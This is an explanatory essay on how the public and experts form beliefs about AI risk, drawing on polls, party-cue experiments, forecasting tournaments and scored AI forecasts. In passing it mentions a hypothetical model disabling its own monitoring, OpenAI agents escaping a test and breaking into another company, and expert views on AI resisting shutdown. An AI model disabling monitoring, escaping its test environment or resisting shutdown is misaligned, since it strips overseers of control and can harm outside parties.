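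A direct attack on the source made a good argument less persuasive, but the argument kept most of its effect. This is the clearest effect of a source cue in any of the experiments on AI. The attack accused the source of belonging to the other side, whereas changing the source's profession or naming a machine as the author had little or no effect. The test isn't pure, because the conversations could develop differently once people had read the warning. The conversations also covered only economics, on which experts largely agree, so an accusation might weaken a claim about extinction more.

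DiGiuseppe and Robison also used another AI model to compare the transcripts. They had thought that suspicious people might stop listening or brush the arguments aside, but they found little sign of either. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Hitchcock thought that a charge of bias puts an audience on its guard, and these transcripts support that view better than his one conversation did. But being on guard didn't help these people, because they were defending beliefs that economists reject.

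## Whether trust leads to uncritical optimism or pessimism

Warning people that ChatGPT was biased made its arguments less persuasive, but the arguments kept most of their effect, so people were still responding to their content. Someone who accepted claims uncritically would believe a speaker she trusted whatever the evidence, even after a correction, as long as the speaker stood by the claim.

Suppose three readers hear that a new model will disable its own monitoring. The table gives made-up figures for how likely each reader thinks this is, depending on who makes the claim and how good the evidence is.

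| Reader | Trusted speaker, strong evidence | Trusted speaker, weak evidence | Distrusted speaker, strong evidence | Distrusted speaker, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the speaker | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Judges only the evidence | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Uses both | 85% | 45% | 60% | 15% |

All three give nearly the same answer when a trusted speaker has strong evidence, though only one of them is uncritical. The figures could also describe a reassuring claim, such as that the model is safe. Most polls record what people believe but not why, so a finding that 80% of people are worried about AI, or that 80% are calm, can't show on its own whether they are thinking for themselves.

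Psychologists have run something closer to the full test on political claims. In 2017 Briony Swire and colleagues showed Americans true and false statements from Donald Trump's presidential campaign, with or without his name. His supporters believed the statements more when they saw his name, and Democrats believed them less. When the researchers explained which statements were false, even Trump's supporters mostly accepted the corrections, though some of their belief in the false statements returned within a week. They still planned to vote for him. Researchers can't run the same test on the claim that AI will kill everyone, because nobody can yet establish whether it is true.

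### Worried about AI and wary of its leaders

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, suggests that many Americans who fear AI didn't get that view from the people who run AI companies, because they don't trust them. In the poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had just been warning about that threat. At least 47% of Americans therefore belonged to both groups.

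Distrust may be part of the reason for the worry, since people who distrust AI companies can think AI is dangerous without the companies telling them so. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities in charge of a hazard thought it less risky, especially when they knew little about it. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended ten days earlier, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, as The Straits Times reports.

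People's views of a technology can also affect whom they trust. In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon studied British attitudes to genetically modified food and concluded that people's trust in regulators was more a result of their general view of the food than a cause of it. Someone who dislikes AI because it may take her job could come to distrust Sam Altman as a result.

Another possibility is that the executives' warnings persuaded people who don't trust them. A listener who thinks Altman cares only about money could still believe his warning if she also thinks fear is bad for sales, because he would then be speaking against his own interest. If many people reasoned this way, worry should have jumped in September. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but the poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so this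 could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Neither question was about human survival, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing either result much.

Many people were also worried about AI before the executives spoke up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier survey of that name, found in March that 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs and that trust in AI was already low. A CBS News (2026) survey in May also found that a majority expected AI to take away jobs. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey from February and March, 42% expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over the next ten years and 17% expected a good one. Gallup (2026) found the sharpest change among adults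 under 30, with the share who thought AI did more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Campaigners have noticed that worry about jobs may make people more willing to hear about catastrophe. Engagious advises its clients to start with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then move on to the Hugging Face break-in, and bring up catastrophe last. But people do distinguish among AI's dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, in which 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. At least 32% of respondents therefore saw a high risk to jobs but not a high risk of extinction.

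The worry and the distrust both predate September, so they probably explain more of the general unease than the executives' admissions do. This is less certain for fear of extinction, because the earlier surveys mostly asked about other things. Pollsters could test the warnings' effect by telling a random half of their sample that the heads of AI companies have warned of a threat to human survival, and then asking everyone how worried they are. If the warnings persuade people, the half who heard about them should be more worried. The comparison would also show whether people who distrust the executives moved as much as those who trust them.

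### Whom people trust

People may also have heard the same warning from somebody they do trust. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) ranks independent scientists first among trusted institutions and reports that people don't trust chief executives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how such AI develops. Respondents ranked international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations ahead of the companies building it.

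Fathom (2025), an organization that promotes new ways to govern AI, found more trust in the companies. In its survey, 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies, and 35% trusted the federal government. That 50% is about double the 24% who told Quinnipiac they trusted the leaders of AI companies. People may think better of a company than of its leader, and "technology companies" brings to mind firms that sell phones as well as firms that build superintelligence. The Quinnipiac poll also came after the break-ins of 2026. Independent experts did best in Fathom's survey too, but the gap between the two polls is a reason to be careful with any single trust figure.

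The word "independent" may matter as much as "scientist" here. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study by Dror Walter and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025, that asked a national sample of Americans to judge scientists on credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. People rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence, believing that AI science was causing unintended consequences. Unfamiliarity probably wasn't the main problem, because ratings didn't significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 even though far more people were using AI by 2025.

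This result is mixed for anyone who wants AI researchers to guide the public. People already suspect that the field is moving recklessly, so they may be quicker to believe an AI scientist who warns them of this than one who reassures them. The study doesn't test this, because its questions were about AI scientists as a group and not about anything they had claimed.

Walter and colleagues also found that the media people used predicted their views of AI science far less well than their views of climate science, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*. This suggests that people weren't simply repeating what their favorite news outlets said about AI, though those outlets may not yet have had clear opinions to repeat.

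Chatbots also make claims about AI, and many people believe them without checking. In the Washington AI Network survey, 15% of Americans said they always check an AI's answer against another source, and another 18% said they do so most of the time. Among daily users, 34% said they always check, perhaps because they have learned from experience how often the answers are wrong. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the real figures are probably lower. A question about checking comes closer to measuring uncritical acceptance than any question about trust, because it is about what people do with a claim they could check.

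### How much the belief matters to people

A strong belief that AI will end humanity ought to affect what people want from politicians. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. The survey ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026, well before the summer's break-ins.

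This leaves about 2% of voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone and also put it in their top two. Most of the 6% who named AI must therefore have had something else in mind, such as jobs. It is strange to think that humanity will probably die out but that the cost of living matters more. Many of the 27% may have hardly thought about their answer, and would have given a different one if the question had been worded differently.

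Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks danger remains theoretical to voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans. There is a hint of this in the poll, where voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already had the most effect.

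People may also leave AI off the list because they feel helpless. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose first worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentions the film *Terminator* and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A question about top issues would miss people who believe in the danger but have given up on doing anything about it, or who think the war in the Middle East is more urgent this year.

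The worry looks more considered when people answer more detailed questions. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but only 17% expected it to help mental health and 5% relations with China. Most Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, only 30% favored halting development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The optimists weren't uncritical either. Of the 7% in the Annenberg survey who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it.

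### Party cues

A politician's party is a much simpler source cue for Americans than a researcher's record. If Americans accept claims about AI uncritically, they should divide by party once the parties take sides. In November 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) still reported no gap in general concern. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found that AI wasn't a polarized issue, though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

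On September 14, 2026, President Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax, compared it with what he calls the "Global Warming Scam", and accused Democrats of spreading it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that he offered himself as a sufficient guardrail. The comparison encourages Republicans to think of AI risk as they already think of climate change, but none of these claims is evidence about what AI systems can do.

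YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll taken four to seven days later. The table lists this poll alongside others from 2026.

| Opinion | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
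| AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times) | October | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (The Pulse of NH) | October | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH) | October | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The parties clearly differ, but Trump's posts may have had little to do with it. Two pollsters asked nearly the same question about regulation, one six months before the posts and the other a month after them, and Republican agreement went from 53% to 54%. The change of pollster could hide a small shift, but a large one toward the president's view should have shown up. A month may also be too short to see an effect, since opinion on climate change took years to divide by party.

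Republicans don't seem to be taking the president's word on data centers either. He has praised the centers and dismissed concern about them as part of the same campaign against AI, yet 58% of Republicans in the October poll opposed one in their own community. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies, though the institute campaigns for such regulation. The president's opinion may count for less on data centers than it might on superintelligence because people can often judge a noisy building nearby for themselves.

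Trump's name makes a bigger difference when the question is about him. In the October poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on regulating AI, a gap of 65 points. When the survey asked the same people whether the government had done too little, without naming a politician, the gap was 24 points. The two questions are different, and people may have answered the one about Harris and Trump partly to support their own side. Still, the 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight policy areas, and 22% in each party thought Harris and Trump would have done about equally well.

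Republicans have also been hearing conflicting messages. *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks seriously. Trump's ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action. Voters haven't decided which party to rely on. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead on handling AI in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the October poll, 26% trusted Democrats more, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither.

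Politicians could still polarize the issue. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, products and jobs. The answers fell into four sets of beliefs, from very hopeful to very threatened, which already correlated with people's politics. The researchers think politicians could exploit these divisions. But people who favor free markets may be hopeful about AI because of their beliefs about markets, so a gap between parties doesn't prove that anyone is following party leaders.

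Deference can help the parties agree. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) found that state legislators from both parties could agree on AI partly because they deferred to academics and other experts whom neither side saw as partisan. Agreement became harder as lobbyists organized and AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions. The findings come from a survey of 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and from case studies of how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to the survey took part, so the case studies are probably the better evidence.

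### Experiments with politicians' names

A fair test would describe the same AI policy to everyone, tell a random half that Trump supports it, and compare the two groups' answers. Researchers don't appear to have published such an experiment on AI risk. The advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) ran a fairly similar poll about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. Its pollsters first described the bill without naming a politician, and Democrats apparently opposed it 57% to 30%. Later they told the Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and 71% wanted their party's leaders to oppose it, with 14% in favor.

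The later question was about what Democratic leaders should do, so the 14-point difference may not be a shift against the bill itself. Someone could like a bill and still want her party to deny Trump a victory. Everyone also answered the questions in the same order, so they had thought about the bill for longer by the time they heard his name.

Experiments on other subjects show that knowing who holds a position can strongly affect whether people accept it. In 2017 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this with policies on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held, especially if they knew little about politics. This is the clearest sign of uncritical acceptance in the research on party cues, since Republicans followed Trump in both directions.

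But a cue can also make people look harder at a policy. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a trade agreement and randomly varied which party supported it. When their own party opposed it or the other party backed it, people liked it less and were more likely to look for more information. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested arguments on 24 issues with about 4,500 Americans, with and without the opposing view of their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's view often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments changed minds about as much when the leader disagreed with them as when people weren't told his view.

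Those people were most like the reader in the table who uses both the speaker and the evidence. If AI is like the other 24 issues, Trump's posts could make Republicans less worried about AI without making them ignore the next incident. The same would apply to Democrats if their leaders began to exaggerate the danger.

University of Maryland researchers gave Americans the full arguments for and against a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. After weighing the arguments, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favored the treaty. The parties might have agreed anyway, since politicians hadn't made the treaty a party issue, and the study had no comparison group that didn't see the arguments.

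### Whether informed people do better

In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and better numerical skills were more divided over climate change along cultural lines. These Americans may have used their skills to defend their own group's view. The finding is a reason to doubt that ordinary people defer because they know too little. If that were why, people who know more should depend less on the presenter and agree more with one another.

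*Most Americans don't trust AI* reports on a Pew survey of more than 1,000 AI experts and 5,000 American adults. About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Many of the experts earn their living from AI, so they could be right about their own prospects even if they are wrong about everyone else's. Despite their optimism, most of the experts, like the public, doubted that the government or private companies would regulate AI responsibly.

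**Field's survey.** For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, two-thirds of them academics. About one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, and he had found most of those through a fellowship program in the field. He asked all the respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

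Respondents who thought an AI would always have an off switch tended to see it as a tool without goals of its own and to consider the catastrophic risks overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The two outlooks overlapped more than their names suggest, because 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought those risks overstated.

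Field found that the less worried experts knew fewer ideas from safety research. Only 21% of the sample knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew about *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

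Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not having read the arguments. That may be true of some experts, but people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Gregory Lewis discounted the faith of philosophers of religion for the same reason. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. And the worried experts knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods, so a skeptic could likewise attribute their worry to a lack of knowledge.

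Field also gave each expert one of four passages at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were a well-known essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more worried on average, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that the experts' outlooks are hard to shift. But only 87 people finished the survey, or about 22 per passage, so he could have detected only a large difference between passages. Experts may also be right not to change their minds after five minutes of reading.

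**Deference among people who follow AI closely.** In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites with long-running debates about AI risk, whose views they deferred to about when transformative AI would arrive. Ninety-one people answered, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a very detailed forecast in 2020, was among the people they named most often. These readers know far more about AI than most people, but many still relied on someone else's judgment.

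Deferring to Cotra isn't necessarily uncritical, since she had shown her reasoning and others could read it. But a reader who deferred to both Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, another influential writer on the subject, would count some of the evidence twice, because Karnofsky based part of his own forecast on her report. A borrowed belief can also go out of date. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, so a reader who missed the update would be deferring to a view she no longer held. Clarke's respondents were volunteers, so their answers can't show how common such deference was.

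In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to get well-informed people to persuade each other. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. From June to October, they made forecasts, argued in teams and could win money for good arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

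Lewis would have wanted both groups to settle somewhere in between, but months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Neither group deferred to the other, even though the superforecasters had better records and the experts knew more about AI. The debate took place before ChatGPT, and AI has since improved faster on several tests than most people in either group expected, but that doesn't settle which group was right about extinction.

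The institute followed up in 2023 with a smaller group, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. They spent about eight weeks reading, talking to experts and discussing why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' stayed near 0.1%. The researchers doubted that either side had made too little effort or misunderstood the other's arguments.

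The two groups agreed more about the distant future. For a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed and how readily people would respond to trouble before it got out of hand. Both groups drew on their general sense of how the world changes, which a single paper on AI was unlikely to alter.

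The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups together. The best candidate was a finding by independent testers that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid a shutdown. The participants estimated that even learning whether testers would find this would close only about 5% of the gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company. That is closer to such a finding than anything the 22 had seen in 2023, though it falls short of surviving a determined attempt to shut them down. The institute could ask the same people for new estimates. A skeptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would still count as a skeptic in any poll, even though evidence had led her to raise her estimate tenfold.

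## Whether credible-seeming sources are accurate, and how to check them

A layperson who chooses a source by its credentials, fame or confidence assumes that these qualities go with being right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing that assumption on forecasts about politics and the economy. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock had 284 experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes of an event, then waited to see what happened. After an election, for example, a government might lose strength, keep it or gain it, and an expert who gave one outcome seven points was giving it a 70% chance.

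The best-known experts made less accurate predictions than the others. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who wrote that more famous and self-confident experts were less accurate, as were more knowledgeable ones beyond a certain point. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) calls fame the only consistent difference that Tetlock found, but in his book Tetlock puts more weight on how experts think. Experts who fitted every event to one big idea did worse than those who borrowed from many ideas and doubted themselves.

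Journalists and audiences like experts who sound sure, so overconfident people are more likely to become famous. Fame itself probably doesn't make anyone a worse forecaster. Tetlock called the experts, the media and the public a "symbiotic triangle". In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%.

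A common way to score such forecasts is to count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then square the difference between that number and the forecast probability. Lower scores are better. Clinton lost, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and one of 98% scores 0.96. If she had won, they would have scored 0.09 and almost zero, and the overconfident experts would have looked like the better forecasters. Over 100 such elections in which the favorite won 70, someone who always said 70% would average 0.21, and someone who always said 98% would average 0.29. One correct call about AI, even a famous one, is therefore weak evidence that the person who made it is a good forecaster.

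### Scored forecasts about AI

Some questions from the 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
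| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favor. That exaggerates their lead, because the four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which affected every row.

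The experts were also too hopeful about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So part of the experts' advantage on AI may come from expecting technology in general to move quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple formula that continued the current trend.

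Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in an earlier test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked predictions of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and their predictions were still too low in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, both did well.

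Many forecasts were still too low in late 2025, even after several years of rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The field had therefore gone from three problems to five, a smaller gain than from one to five.

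People with strong views on AI have also made forecasts with specific dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They graded their predictions for the first year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Todd (2026) scored many forecasters, including himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that steers people toward work on AI risk, so the claim in his title suits his cause, but he lists his own misses in detail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. It has no named author, so its verdicts are best treated as leads to check.

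| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open math problem in about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Too slow | Todd |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow | Todd |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company reaches $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow | Todd |
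| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | AI Futures Project |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Didn't happen | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Didn't happen | Too fast | AI Forecast Ledger |

The accuracy of *AI 2027* is hard to sum up in one number, as its authors found when they graded it. Averaging by category, they estimate that the things they could measure moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging over single predictions would have given a more flattering 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do. Progress on the length of coding tasks was either on pace or at two thirds of it, depending on whether one uses the forecast they meant to publish or the graph they did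 publish, which contained an error. They also graded vaguer statements, and admitted that one passage about how companies train their models was easy to get right because it was already true. By October Todd put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

Critics sometimes say that AI 2027 predicted superintelligence in 2027. According to the authors' note on the scenario's website, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their median estimates were later.

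The ledger lists one hit and four misses among the forecasts it has settled, and two of the misses are forecasts by Amodei and Altman. Yet Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who expected their six-month forecasts to take between six and 18 months would have done well. These findings can differ because the ledger grades forecasts only as right or wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* marks a forecaster wrong for giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025. If OpenAI's September proof holds up, his forecast was less than a year too early, while the median AI researcher's was about 28 years too late. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof.

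Some skeptical claims now look wrong. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. But skeptics were right about employment and economic output. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on either by now, and it hasn't had one. AI didn't always beat forecasts on benchmarks either. People in one survey expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it scored 81%.

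AI also does much worse at real work than its test scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI in late 2026. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates of this task length based on test scores were 33 to 41 times as long, and those in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long. Todd and Naam could both be right, since Todd says nearly everyone underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while Naam says people who extrapolate from tests overestimate how well it does at work.

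None of the usual marks of a good source predicted accuracy very well. Researchers who knew the technology beat superforecasters on AI tests, but missed the progress in mathematics by decades. Hinton and Musk were wrong despite their fame. Superforecasters had little to gain from either answer and were the furthest off on AI tests, while company leaders, with billions at stake, may have come closer. A listener who ignored the leaders' forecasts because they owned shares would have been less accurate than one who added a year to those forecasts.

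### Why a good record doesn't validate a p(doom)

A reader might reasonably trust the forecasters who were right about AI tests and adopt their p(doom) as well. But the probability of catastrophe depends on more than how fast AI improves. A simple version has three parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(people lose control, if it does) × P(catastrophe, if they lose control)

Suppose two forecasters have identical records on tests, and each calculates p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of three parts. Both give the first part 60%. One gives the other two parts 50% and 40%, so her p(doom) is 12%. The other gives them 5% and 2%, so his is 0.06%. Her figure is 200 times his, and no test score can show which of them is right about control.

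When AI does better on tests than forecasters expected, their risk estimates should change, but by less than people may expect. Suppose the median superforecaster, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, thought there was a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough to cause it. If he became certain that AI would become that powerful, his estimate would only double to 0.76%, far below the experts' 3%. It could rise further if faster progress also left people less time to prepare.

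In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risks. This evidence is weak, because there were only 38 questions and many had nothing to do with AI, but it doesn't support either side's claim to be the better judge of extinction risk. Short-range accuracy is only loosely linked even to views on when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because she thinks tests measure progress toward it poorly. She could predict every test score correctly and still disagree with everyone else about the date.

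Forecasts of actual harm would be more relevant. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, made an unusually successful set of predictions in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of his co-authors, lists the exceptions. He expected American limits on chip exports to China about two years later than they came, and AI that could win at the board game Diplomacy about three years later than it came. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. This is only one example, but it shows that a forecaster can underestimate how soon AI will gain an ability while overestimating how much people will misuse it.

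Reassuring forecasts need the same care. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic of the scenario predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scariness that already existed in 2025. Readers can disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in has already refuted this prediction, because they find different things scary. A forecast of the number of break-ins, or of models that evade a shutdown, would have been much easier to grade.

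### OpenAI's 99.9%

A reader can check some claims without waiting. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the company's new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few moves as possible. Saturating a test means scoring so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

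OpenAI knows its own model better than anyone, but it was also selling it. The company would have been foolish to invent the number, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, was about to publish its own results. So the reader has good reason to believe that Astra scored 99.9% on some setup, but much less reason to believe it did so on the standard one. Suppose OpenAI would announce saturation 95% of the time if Astra had managed it on the standard setup, and 90% of the time if it had managed it only on OpenAI's preferred setup. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the announcement hardly helps the reader tell these two cases apart.

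The primary page, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two sets of results, each from a different *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they select. The other harness uses memory features designed by the model's provider, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations to fit the model's input limit.

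| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the provider's features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. ARC Prize calls the model a step change in what AI can do, but doesn't claim it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human does. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

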